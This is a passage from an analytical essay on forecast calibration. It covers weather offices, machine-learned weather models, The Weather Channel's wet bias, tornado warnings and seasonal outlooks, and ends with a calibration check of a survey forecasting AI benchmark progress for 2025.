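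This is one of the better pieces of evidence that institutions affect skill, because we can compare the offices with the computer guidance on the same days. An easy winter should have improved the computer's scores too. But the evidence covers only one winter, and Snellman, who ran the division responsible for the program, openly wanted to show that people mattered. Some winters may also suit human forecasters better than a regression. The offices began seeing their scores and competing with each other at the same time, so we can't tell which made them improve. Ranking can also discourage honest forecasts. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by giving the probability they believe, but an office that is slightly behind near the end of a season may have more to gain from a bold guess than from an honest 60%.

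The evidence that forecasters had been losing skill before the program is weaker. Snellman points to a few years in which scores at Chicago fell and human forecasts in the West improved less than the guidance did. He admits that graphs of such scores are easy to misread. For example, Chicago's forecasts improved significantly after he left the staff there in 1951, but that doesn't show that his leaving caused the improvement.

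A weather office in Winnipeg, Canada, had a somewhat similar experience. In 2001 it handed its extended forecasts entirely to the computer, mainly because of workload, and complaints increased, especially from meteorologists who were sure they could do better. The same year it began scoring its public forecasts in detail, weighting errors according to a survey of what the public cared about. Purcell reports considerable improvement afterward and attributes it to the scoring data and a revival of short-range forecasting techniques. As in the western United States, forecasters improved when they could see their results and had something specific to work on.

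By then much of an American forecaster's day went into editing. The computer produces numbers for every small square on a map, and the forecaster adjusts them by hand. Mass (2018), a critic of this system, argues that the work generally doesn't improve the forecast. Editing made more sense when models were coarse and a local forecaster could add the effect of a valley or a lake, but newer models include such details. Editing also produces a single forecast, and nobody has time to edit all 50 members of an ensemble. The work is poor practice for a crisis, so forecasters could lose skill even while working hard.

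### Models that learn from past weather

Since 2025, computer guidance has included machine-learned weather models, which replace the physical equations with a neural network. A neural network is a program that adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output matches examples, in this case decades of reconstructed global weather. It learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and repeating that step gives a forecast for the coming days. These models still depend on physics, because scientists use physical models to produce both the reconstructions and the starting conditions.

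The European Centre put its first such model, the AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It reported that the new models beat its physical ones by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The US weather agency followed in December 2025 with a model based on one from Google DeepMind. It uses 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's main physical model, and early results suggested that the ensemble version stays skillful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physical ensemble. At the old rate of a day per decade, that gain would have taken close to ten years.

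The European Centre trains its ensemble on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to a range of outcomes. Like the regressions of 1972, the network therefore scores best in training when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

These models leave less for people to add in some important cases. During the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's experimental hurricane model predicted storm tracks more accurately on average than the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center, according to preliminary scores compiled by hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy. The official forecasters could consult many models, so this resembles the earlier result for cloud amount, where people would have done better to copy the best guidance. But one season has few storms, and identifying the best model is much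 easier afterward than before the season starts.

Machine-learned models are weaker than physical models at predicting extremes. The US agency said that the first version of its new model predicted hurricane tracks better than the physical model at longer ranges, but hurricane strength worse. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading machine-learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and found that the European Centre's physical model did better. The learned models tended to predict values less extreme than those that occurred.

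Another 2025 experiment, by Qiang Sun and colleagues, helps explain why. They removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and its forecasts of such storms were much too weak. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A network can thus forecast an event that is new to a region, but it has trouble with one unlike anything in its training data. Physical equations apply to record storms as well as ordinary ones, and a human forecaster who understands them may notice that a forecast is too mild. People can probably still add the most in such cases, but the cases are so rare that it could take many years of scores to find out whether they do.

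## The Weather Channel's bias toward rain

The Weather Channel, an American television network with a popular website, forecasts the same rain as the National Weather Service and finds out just as quickly whether it fell. Its forecasters can also read the government's forecasts for free. If predictable weather and quick feedback were enough to make forecasters well calibrated, the company's probabilities should be about as good as the government's.

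Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the rain probabilities on the company's website from November 2004 to January 2006. They started with one city in each state and dropped the eight that were more than 20 km from the nearest weather station. That left 42 cities and about 169,000 forecasts for the same day and each of the next nine days. Each forecast covered the hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

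The same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, but the low ones were not. The company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times.

The scoring may explain a little of this, because Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts late each morning and ignored any rain that had already fallen. Same-day forecasts therefore had fewer hours in which to come true. Rain followed 18.0% of them, compared with 21.2% of next-day forecasts. If the missing hours lowered the rate of rain after 20% forecasts by the same proportion, the corrected rate would be about 6.5% instead of 5.5%, which is still only a third of the stated chance.

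This large error did little harm to the company's overall score. Relabeling every same-day 20% as 5.5% would have lowered the Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089 and raised the skill score from 0.36 to about 0.40. The problem is easy to miss in the overall score but obvious in a calibration table. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) describes a similar problem in several leading AI weather models, which often predict a little rain on days that stay dry. The predicted drizzle barely affects a standard measure of error, but a farmer who needs a dry day for harvesting would find far too few in the forecast.

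### Viewers who resent unexpected rain

The best-known explanation comes from Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, which a reader quotes under an Econlib blog post (2014). Silver argues that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus, so The Weather Channel, which depends on its audience, has reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. He says the company admits doing this on purpose. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist there, told him that if the forecasts had no bias toward rain, "we'd probably be in trouble".

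*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the related point that forecasters do best by exaggerating the probability of an extreme event if they know people will evaluate them only when one happens. Similarly, if viewers checked the forecast only on wet days, the safest forecast would always be a 100% chance of rain.

Real viewers are presumably less one-sided. Suppose a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is *p* announces *f*, and that viewers' annoyance follows the Brier penalty, except that it counts *k* times as much when it rains. The expected annoyance is

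*kp*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

which is lowest when

*f*/(1 − *f*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Announcing 20% when the real chance is 5.5% makes sense if *k* is about 4.3. With that *k*, the forecaster should also announce 65% when the chance is 30%, and 81% when it is 50%. But the company's short-range forecasts in the middle of the scale were about right, so the incentive can't have worked in this simple way.

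Perhaps rain angers viewers only when the forecast sounded dry. The company would then protect itself by raising 5% to 20%, but gain nothing by raising 50% to 80%. This explanation fits better, but a company trying not to surprise viewers with rain should rarely forecast 0%. The Weather Channel did so in a quarter of its same-day forecasts, though rain may have been practically impossible on many of those days.

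Silver also cites a study of local television in Kansas City. According to The World's *bad weather* (2013), it began when a fifth-grader, Stefanie Eggleston, had to track the weather for a week for school. She and her father then recorded the 10 p.m. news on every local network station for seven months, and also tracked the National Weather Service's forecasts. When a station's meteorologist gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. Seven months can't include many forecasts of 100%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the error toward rain is consistent with Silver's argument.

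Oklahoma City's media made the opposite error. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, scored two outlets that gave numerical chances of rain up to seven days ahead. Both gave too low a chance of rain, and the error grew at longer range. For the seventh day, one outlet gave a 0% chance on 73% of days, and it rained on a fifth of those. At the same range, it rained slightly more often when the other outlet forecast a 0% chance than when it forecast 20%.

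An outlet that feared complaints about unexpected rain probably wouldn't behave like this, unless it assumed that viewers forget a forecast within a week. Brooks and colleagues suspected that the outlets had either never checked their own forecasts or cared about something other than accuracy, possibly ratings. So a commercial motive doesn't necessarily produce a bias toward rain, and it can even give a station a reason to measure its accuracy. According to Scripps' *NBC ACTION WEATHER PLUS TEAM CERTIFIED KANSAS CITY'S MOST ACCURATE FORECAST*, a Kansas City station advertised that an outside firm had certified its forecasts as the city's most accurate for the fourth year in a row. That certification compares the station with its local rivals, so it doesn't show that the forecasts were well calibrated.

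A bias toward rain doesn't help viewers, even though getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) explains that a biased forecast can't lead to lower average costs than an unbiased one, even when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose moving a picnic indoors costs $10 and a soaked picnic costs $100. The host should then move if the chance of rain is above 10%, the same cutoff as for closing the subway before a blizzard. At a true chance of 5.5%, staying outside costs $5.50 on average, but a host who hears "20%" moves indoors and loses $10. The host's cutoff already accounts for a soaked picnic being worse than a needless move, so a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain counts that difference a second time.

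### Software that changed the probability

Before Silver's book came out, Rose had explained to Bickel and Kim how the company produced its numbers. The procedure suggests a less deliberate cause:

1. Computers supplied guidance, including a chance of rain.
2. A forecaster who disagreed changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", but did not edit the probability directly.
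3. Software then found the smallest change to the underlying weather values that would make them consistent with the new description.
4. The website showed the highest chance of rain for any hour between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., after rounding.

The software treated any chance of rain up to 29% as a dry forecast. Suppose the guidance gave a 45% chance, and a forecaster who believed the chance was 5% changed the description to dry. The smallest change that made the forecast count as dry would lower the chance only to 29%. Bickel and Kim suspected that something like this had happened because the software treated all "dry" probabilities as nearly equivalent. This would explain why same-day forecasts of 20% and 30% were too high, while those of 40% and above were fine.

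Publishing the highest hourly chance of rain as the chance for the whole day would by itself make forecasts too dry, so it doesn't explain the bias. As the Econlib post points out, the chance of rain during a day can't be lower than the chance during any one of its hours. If three hours each have an independent 20% chance and the others have none, the chance of rain at some point is 49%, but the company would publish 20%. The hourly numbers behind its forecasts of a low chance of rain must therefore have been too high.

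Machine-learned models can also forecast too much rain, even without an audience to please. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) argues that a model trained on a sample with too many rainy cases will forecast more rain than one trained on a representative sample. Testing it on a similarly rainy sample hides the problem and favors whichever of two models forecasts more rain. So a bias toward rain doesn't by itself show that anyone intended it.

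Still, the company chose its software, and its beliefs about its audience influenced the forecasts. For the eighth day ahead, where human forecasters rarely changed the computer's numbers, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues later reported that the company avoided 50% on purpose, because it believed people would take the number as an admission of ignorance. But where it rains on about a fifth of days, 50% is a strong forecast, because it is more than twice the usual rate.

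The software seems to better explain where on the scale the bias appeared, and incentives seem to better explain why the company tolerated it. Changing the software while keeping the same audience would have been a good test, but there is no record of anyone trying it.

### What the human forecasters added

The company's forecasters seldom intervened more than six days ahead. The skill score fell from 0.36 for same-day forecasts to 0.05 for six days ahead, zero for seven and −0.12 for eight. Eight days ahead, people would have done better to use the base rate. Nine days ahead, the observed frequency of rain was between 12% and 32% whatever the stated chance, yet the company still gave forecasts of 0% and 60%.

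Bickel and Kim concluded that human forecasters added considerable skill to the nearer forecasts, even though their editing introduced the bias at the low end. This is plausible, but Bickel and Kim had no unedited computer forecasts for those days to compare with the edited ones. The skill of a rival company's forecasts, CustomWeather's, also collapsed after the sixth day. Its founder told Bickel and colleagues that the data for longer ranges were coarser and contained no useful rain probabilities, so the company had to derive them from predicted amounts of rain. The Weather Channel may have had a similar problem, in which case the lack of human editing explains only part of its drop in skill.

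### The company and the government on the same days

Bickel and colleagues also scored the company's forecasts in their 2008–10 study of the government's. These are the skill scores:

| Days ahead | Company, October–March | Government, October–March | Company, April–September | Government, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.330 | 0.358 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.409 | 0.278 | 0.295 |
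| 3 | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.199 | 0.223 |

The government was ahead in every row, even though the researchers counted blanks on its website as forecasts of zero. The company was at some disadvantage in western states, where its forecast period started up to three hours later than the government's. But in the Northeast, where the periods matched, the government's winter skill scores were still 11% to 25% higher. The company was ahead in only three of the 54 combinations of region, season and lead time, and two of those were in the West, despite its disadvantage there.

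Bickel and colleagues concluded that in most cases the company added no skill to the government's forecasts. The company's lower scores don't quite prove this, because a worse forecast can still contain information that a better one lacks. In Oklahoma City, for example, the average of five sources' forecasts of the daily high was more accurate than any of the five from the second day on. But the company could have matched the government at short range by copying its forecasts.

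The company's average next-day forecast for April to September had been 6.4 percentage points too high in 2004–06. By 2008–10 it was only 0.6 points too high. This looks like a cure until one checks the individual probabilities. *What's the chance of rain?*, a set of regional tables from the same data, gives the frequency of rain after each next-day forecast in those months:

| Stated chance | South | Northeast | West |
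|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| 40% | 45% | 52% | 42% |
| 50% | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 58% |
| 70% | 76% | 87% | 84% |

A forecast of 20% was still roughly two to three times the observed frequency. The average had improved partly because many of the higher forecasts were now too low, which canceled out the exaggeration in the lower ones. We can't tell from this whether the 20% forecasts had improved, because the earlier figure of 5.5% was for same-day forecasts.

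Rose had worked closely with Bickel and Kim on the first study, which they hoped would help the company improve. Their paper came out in December 2008, so the company had a published calibration table showing the problem during nearly all of the second study. Bickel and colleagues thought the remaining oddities came from "easily changeable policies" rather than the difficulty of forecasting rain. For years, the company could quickly see whether it had rained at thousands of places, but the bias remained. To fix it, somebody had to calculate the scores and the company needed a reason to act on them.

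ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* (2020) covers 1,108 locations around the world from 2015 to 2018. Rain followed The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts 37% of the time. The scoring method probably explains much of this apparent bias toward dry weather, because rain followed the 20% forecasts of all five companies in the comparison between 34% and 38% of the time. ForecastWatch counted rain over the full 24 hours, so if The Weather Channel was still forecasting only for the daytime, rain at night would make its forecasts look too low.

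The Weather Company now advertises its accuracy. Its *TWCo widens lead as world's most accurate forecaster* reports that The Weather Channel finished first most often in ForecastWatch's comparison of 24 providers on 84 measures, based on more than 600 million forecasts from 2021 to 2024. Advertising its accuracy gives the company a commercial reason to care about its scores, and its forecasts may well have improved. But a count of first places doesn't show whether it now rains on 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain.

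## Tornadoes and seasonal outlooks, where feedback is rare or slow

A rain forecaster sees many outcomes every month, each within a day or two of the forecast. Tornado and seasonal forecasters share the same profession and tradition of scoring, but tornado forecasters have few cases to learn from, and seasonal forecasters wait much longer for each outcome. The United States had about 1,400 tornadoes a year from 2008 to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). That averages 11 or 12 a year for each of the service's 122 local offices. Only 44 a year were severe, meaning 3 or higher on a damage scale from 0 to 5, so an average office would see one about every three years.

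### Putting a number on tornadoes

Researchers have long asked forecasters for tornado probabilities, including in experiments that Murphy and Winkler published in 1982, which are listed by the government's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL, 1997). *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches* describes a later test by Vescio and Thompson, two forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, during their ordinary shifts in 1997 and 1998. The center issues "watches" for areas where tornadoes or severe thunderstorms could form, typically about the size of West Virginia. Before each of 166 watches, the two forecasters wrote down the chance of at least one tornado in the area, choosing from 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

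The forecasters were well calibrated. They gave a 50% chance of tornadoes for 68 watches, and tornadoes occurred in 47% of those. Their Brier score was 0.19. Tornadoes occurred in 63 of the 166 watches, so forecasting that frequency (38%) every time would have scored about 0.235. Their skill score relative to that baseline was therefore about 0.19.

Some of this came from knowing the base rate. About half of all tornado watches in the 1990s contained a tornado, and 50% was also the probability forecasters gave most often. But always forecasting 50% for tornado watches and 25% for thunderstorm watches would have scored about 0.22, so the forecasters knew more than the base rate. Tornadoes are rare, but they were fairly common in the experiment because the forecasts covered large areas and only dangerous days.

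The same two people also predicted, without probabilities, how strong the worst tornado in each watch would be. They said "strong" for 52 watches, but only 8 (15%) had a strong tornado, which Vescio and Thompson call a tendency to overforecast. Still, strong tornadoes followed only 2% of their "weak" forecasts, so the labels, like Finley's tornado forecasts, contained information that a simple count of errors doesn't show.

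Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, argued that the yes-or-no format gives forecasters a reason to overforecast rare disasters, and that using probabilities removes it. A forecaster who believes the chance of a strong tornado is 15% has to say either "strong" or "weak", and wrongly saying "weak" is the worse mistake. Vescio and Thompson's results fit this argument well, though they come from two people who also designed the experiment.

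A much larger record also counts against the idea that forecasters naturally exaggerate rare dangers. The Storm Prediction Center publishes a daily map with the chance of a tornado, damaging wind or large hail within 25 miles of any point. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored the maps for 2009 to 2016 and found that tornadoes happened more often than forecast. One of their scoring methods creates some of this error because it treats everywhere between the 5% and 10% lines as 5%, but tornadoes still happened more often than forecast when the researchers interpolated between the lines.

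The skill scores for the same day were low:

| Event | All severe cases | Most severe cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| Hail | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Wind | 0.093 | −0.001 |

These numbers are much lower than the skill score of 0.36 or more for rain, but they should be interpreted with care. The baseline already includes the location and time of year, so forecasters get no credit for knowing that Oklahoma has tornadoes in May. They also have to name a 25-mile circle hours ahead for a tornado that may last ten minutes.

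Calibration may be worse for the least familiar cases. Nowicki compared forecasters' probability estimates for nighttime, cool-season tornadoes in the Southeast with those from a statistical model. The estimates differed noticeably, although the model could be wrong too.

### Warnings, misses and false alarms

A tornado warning tells people in a small area to take shelter now, and the local office either issues one or doesn't. The service's official goals are to warn of at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' notice on average, and keep false alarms to at most 71% of warnings. Bewley and colleagues found that it had met the false-alarm goal in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently missed the other two. NOAA, the service's parent agency, reports in *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* that forecasters issue about 2,900 warnings a year. At the 71% limit, about 2,060 of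 those would be false alarms.

Notice time is publicly defined as the time from the warning to the tornado, but the published average is longer than that definition would give. Since late 2007 the service has calculated the notice for every minute of a tornado's path and averaged the results. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas touched down 7 minutes before the warning and lasted 16 minutes. By the public definition, the notice was zero, but averaging over the path gives 2.65 minutes, because someone in the path at the tornado's last minute had 9. Nationally, the official method adds 0.85 minutes, or 12%, which implies an average of about 8 minutes instead of 7. Both averages count a tornado with no warning as zero, so people who did get a warning usually had longer.

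False alarms on 71% of warnings may sound like gross overconfidence. To see why it need not be, imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who looks at 1,000 storms. The forecaster gives 20 of them a 60% chance of a tornado, 50 a 30% chance, 130 a 10% chance and 800 a 1% chance. These storms produce 48 tornadoes. The forecaster still has to decide how high the chance must be before issuing a warning. The last two columns add up the harm, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed tornado as either 5 or 20:

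| Warn at or above | Tornadoes warned | False alarms | Total harm (miss = 5) | Total harm (miss = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 40% | 188 | 728 |
| 30% | 56% | 61% | 148 | 463 |
| 10% | 83% | 80% | 200 | 320 |
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 952 | 952 |

Only the cutoff differs between rows. The forecaster's knowledge and calibration stay the same, and no change of cutoff improves both percentages at once. The best cutoff in the table is 10% if a missed tornado is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 30% if it is only 5 times as bad. With the 10% cutoff, four in five warnings are false. False alarms may also do harm that this comparison leaves out, since people who have sheltered for nothing several times might ignore the next warning.

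The service has moved its cutoff for issuing warnings in practice. When it was missing its false-alarm target in 2005, NOAA explained that detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, which emergency managers and the media had called "tolerable" in surveys if warnings became earlier and more accurate. By 2012 the service seems to have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that false alarms, the share of tornadoes warned and the notice time all fell that year, when the usual warning also became shorter. Brooks and Correia separated skill from the cutoff and found hardly any change in skill, which neither false alarms nor detection would have shown alone.

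That separation, though, requires an assumption about how often forecasters correctly issued no warning, because nobody knows how to count the times when a tornado didn't happen. Glahn (2005), commenting on an earlier analysis by Brooks, pointed out that this number is probably huge and would dominate any score that included it. It is also hard to distinguish a change in forecasters' cutoff from a year when storms were easier or harder to judge.

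A tornado warning is better understood as a decision to act at some probability below 100% than as a claim that a tornado is certain. NSSL's *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer for forecasters, treats a yes-or-no forecast as a probability forecast limited to 0% and 100%, and by that standard the warnings are very overconfident. We can check the calibration only if forecasters also record the probability behind each decision. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) recommends something close to this, with even yes-or-no forecasts scored by a proper rule based on probabilities.

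Giving the public those probabilities has mixed effects. In two experiments in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people who saw probabilities understood the risk better and trusted the warnings more than people who saw only an outlined area. When the outline marked a 10% chance, those who saw probabilities made better sheltering decisions at high probabilities but worse ones at low. When it marked about 30%, their decisions were better overall.

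### Someone has to see the tornado

A rain gauge records rain whether or not anyone is watching, but the service learns about tornadoes from spotters and damage surveys. As in Finley's time, a correct warning may be recorded as a false alarm because nobody saw the tornado. In 2018, warnings for densely populated areas had fewer false alarms than those for sparsely populated ones, possibly because forecasters took more care over cities or because cities had more witnesses.

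The strength of a tornado is even harder to establish, because the official scale measures damage. Vescio and Thompson note that a tornado has to damage something to get more than the lowest rating, so a violent one in open country can count as weak. Some of their 44 failed forecasts of strong tornadoes may therefore have been right. Reports also vary in quality. In *Comparing Historic Preliminary SPC Tornado Storm Reports to the Final Number of Verified Tornadoes*, Carlson, Brooks and colleagues describe inconsistent reporting methods that cause problems for local offices. Herman and colleagues had no better data, so they treated every report as a real event and every absence of a report as a quiet day.

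The official scores also ignore how dangerous each tornado was. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the goals are the same whatever a tornado's intensity. Most tornadoes are weak, so an office could improve its score considerably without getting better at warning of the few that kill people.

### Seasonal outlooks and a base rate that moved

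Once a month, the government's Climate Prediction Center forecasts whether each part of the country will be warmer or colder, and wetter or drier, than normal. Its outlooks reach more than a year ahead. The December 1994 set included one for January to March 1996, so the forecasters waited more than 15 months for the result.

For each of 102 areas, the center divided the temperatures of 1961–90 into three equal groups: cool, near normal and warm. The starting forecast is therefore a one-third chance of each. If forecasters see signs of a warm season, such as El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), they raise the chance of "warm" and lower the chance of "cool" by the same amount. A forecast might be 50% warm, 33% near normal and 17% cool. Often they see no useful signs and leave all three at one-third.

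*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) found very low skill for both temperature and precipitation at every range. The main reason was that forecasters started from 1961–90 base rates, but 1995–98 was warmer and wetter. For three-month seasons starting two weeks after the forecast, they gave "warm" an average chance of 35%, but 49% of the outcomes were warm.

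They could nevertheless tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Wilks fitted a straight line to the results, and it gives roughly these frequencies for the same forecasts:

| Stated chance of a warm season | How often it was warm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 77% |

The numbers are all too low, but they are in the right order. Wilks compares this to a gambler who correctly calculates the odds for two ordinary dice when one of them has a second 6 in place of its 3. The extra 6 raises the average throw from 7 to 7.5.

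The forecasts were too low by 13.8 points on average, which added 0.138², or 0.019, to the miscalibration penalty in their Brier score. Their resolution, which measures how well they separated the cases, was only 0.012, so the outdated base rate worsened the score by more than the forecasters' information improved it. That information was real but limited. With the base rate near one half, a resolution of 0.012 would give a skill score of only about 0.05 even with perfect calibration.

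Temperature forecasts had some resolution even at the longest range. Precipitation forecasts were useful overall only up to about two and a half months ahead, and in the north-central and northeastern states they were probably useless at any range.

Wilks then worked out a correction, which moves the average forecast to the observed frequency and stretches or shrinks the differences around it:

corrected forecast = *a* × (forecast − average forecast) + observed frequency

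For the warm seasons above, the best value of *a* was 2.1, so a stated 40% becomes 2.1 × (40 − 35) + 49, or about 60%. A value above 1 means the forecasters should have moved further from the average. A correction looks better than it is when it is fitted to the same forecasts it corrects, and Wilks did not expect these values to suit later outlooks.

Wilks reports that by 1999 the center's forecasters had recognized the bias and begun to take the changing climate into account. This is hard because they have to decide how much of the past to use. If they calculate the share of the last 10 winters that were warm, chance typically shifts the result by about 15 percentage points. Using 30 winters reduces that to about 9 points, but the older winters come from a colder climate.

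Slow feedback must have made the bias harder to notice. Four years contain only 16 separate seasons, and with a true chance of one-third, luck moves the observed frequency at one place by about 12 percentage points. But slow feedback may not have caused the bias. The center's earlier outlooks, from 1982 to 1994, were well calibrated, though their forecasters also had to wait months for results. Those outlooks stayed closer to the base rate, which makes calibration easier, and extended only up to three months ahead. Even so, they suggest that people can stay calibrated with slow feedback when the base rate is stable.

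### Making up for missing cases

Meteorologists have several ways to get more experience than the weather alone provides. The simplest is to pool cases from many offices. If forecasters say 10% when the true chance is 15%, they need roughly 150 to 200 such forecasts to distinguish the error from chance. An office that issued one with each of its roughly 24 warnings a year would need at least six years to collect that many, while the whole country would need about three weeks. Pooling works for finding errors, since nobody could have discovered the 2012 change in warnings or the bias in the tornado maps from one office's records.

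Pooling may also help forecasters learn. Vescio and Thompson worked at a national center that issues several hundred watches a year, so they had seen far more dangerous days than most local forecasters. But we don't know how well they would have done without that experience. Pooled results can also hide differences between offices. Bewley and colleagues found that offices with similar numbers of tornadoes still differed a lot in how many they warned of and how often they raised false alarms.

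Forecasters can also run the current model on the weather of past years. A seasonal forecaster gets only one winter a year to learn from, but rerunning 30 past winters shows how the model would have done in each. Statisticians can then correct the model's usual errors, as they do for rain. The rain guidance is good evidence that learning from past model forecasts works, because by the 1980s it matched human forecasters two days ahead. But past runs can't show that a base rate has changed since. A correction based on 1961–90 would have had the same cool bias in 1995–98 as the forecasters did.

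Forecasters also train on simulators that replay past storms, so a newcomer can face more severe tornadoes in a week than their office will see in ten years. The replays need to include plenty of threatening storms that produced no tornado, or trainees will learn a base rate that is far too high. It's hard to tell whether this training improves real warnings, because an office's results also depend on its storms, its radar and its cutoff for issuing a warning.

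The same difficulty affects new technology. The NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 Accomplishments Report* (2026) describes Warn-on-Forecast, a model the service began using as a demonstration in 2025. That March, forecasters with access to it alerted emergency workers in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a severe tornado. We can't judge from one impressive case how many such alerts would be false. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had put ten tornado research projects into operation since 2020 without measuring whether any of them improved its warnings.

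### Rare and distant events are also harder to predict

The atmosphere limits the skill of tornado and seasonal forecasts however much practice forecasters get, so a lack of feedback may not fully explain why that skill is low. Gensini, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *The Extended-Range Tornado Activity Forecast (ERTAF) Project*, think that consistently skillful daily forecasts are unlikely beyond nine days for tornadoes and twelve for hail.

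A few comparisons hold feedback roughly constant. The Storm Prediction Center forecasts severe weather of any kind both two and three days ahead. Forecasters wait only a day longer for the results of the three-day forecasts, yet Herman and colleagues found that skill fell from 0.055 at two days to 0.028 at three. The extra day's wait can hardly explain that, so most of the drop must come from the weather being harder to predict further ahead. Skill was also about zero for the most severe winds but positive for the strongest tornadoes, so rarity doesn't explain everything either.

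The seasonal outlooks allow a similar comparison, since the same center issued its temperature and precipitation forecasts together and waited equally long for both results. At the shortest ranges, the resolution of its forecasts was 0.012 for warm seasons but only 0.005 for wet ones. Yet the probabilities were too low by similar amounts, 14 points for warm seasons and 13 for wet ones. Predictability seems to account for the difference in resolution, and the outdated base rate for most of the miscalibration. We can't tell from either comparison how much better the forecasters would have been with faster feedback or more cases.

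## Forecasts of AI progress a year ahead

Weather forecasters make forecasts and see the results every day. The closest thing forecasters of AI have is a yearly survey by AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter about AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took the survey and forecast where several measures of AI would stand at the end of that year.

Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the answers, found that about three-quarters of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

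Five of the questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard math problems. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, Cybench has tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and OSWorld has simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 means performance equal to that of human experts. The last column of this table shows how far off a forecast of no change would have been.

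| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
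| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The forecasters beat "no change" on everything except public concern, where "no change" did much better. But "no change" is a very weak baseline for a benchmark, because the best score so far can only go up. A trend line fixed in advance would be a tougher test.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high. These errors offset each other when the two groups were combined.

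Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. This is the closest thing to a calibration table for AI forecasters:

| Question | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% of 146 |
| RE-Bench | 87% of 149 |
| OSWorld | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 77% of 132 |
| Public concern | 73% of 111 |
| Cybench | 70% of 130 |
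| Revenue | 58% of 111 |

About 702 of the 906 ranges, or 77%, contained the result. This is close to 80%, so these forecasters were about as well calibrated as the Denver forecasters, whose 75% temperature ranges contained the temperature 73.5% of the time. But the Denver figure came from 132 separate forecasts, and this one comes from only seven outcomes. One surprising result can make dozens of people's ranges wrong at once, so the 77% could easily have been 60% or 90%.

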